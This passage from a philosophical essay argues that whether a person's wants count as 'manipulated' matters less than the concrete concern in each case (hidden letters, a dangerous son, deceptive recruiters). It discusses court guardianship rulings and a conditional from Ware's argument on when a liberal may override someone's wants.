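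A judge could do the same with wants. The concern about Mrs Hall is that she doesn't know about some letters, and the obvious remedy is to show them to her. The concern about Mr Meyers is that he may die in his son's care and can't see his son clearly. Carers might deal with the danger, but perhaps nothing would make him see his son clearly. The concern about Molko is that people lied to him and then hardly left him alone for weeks, which is a reason to make recruiters say who they are. The judge learns nothing more in any of these cases by deciding whether to call the want manipulated.

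This works better for moral advice than for law. People need to know in advance when they could lose control of their own lives, and the California Court of Appeal rejected the phrase about artful and designing persons because it left too much to each judge's impression. Vavuris did, in a way, ask what was worrying about the case before him, and the parents' love moved him. A precise rule would have restrained him, but the precise rule that the appeal court applied is about food, clothing and shelter and doesn't mention manipulation.

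Gibert and Barnhill therefore weaken the claim that the definition of manipulation decides whose wants a liberal may override, but they don't settle the underlying dispute. If we delete the word "manipulated" from Ware's argument, its conclusion is still that a liberal may override B's wants only if C holds. We still have to decide what C is, and whether it permits a judge to do more than delay B's decision and give him the facts.
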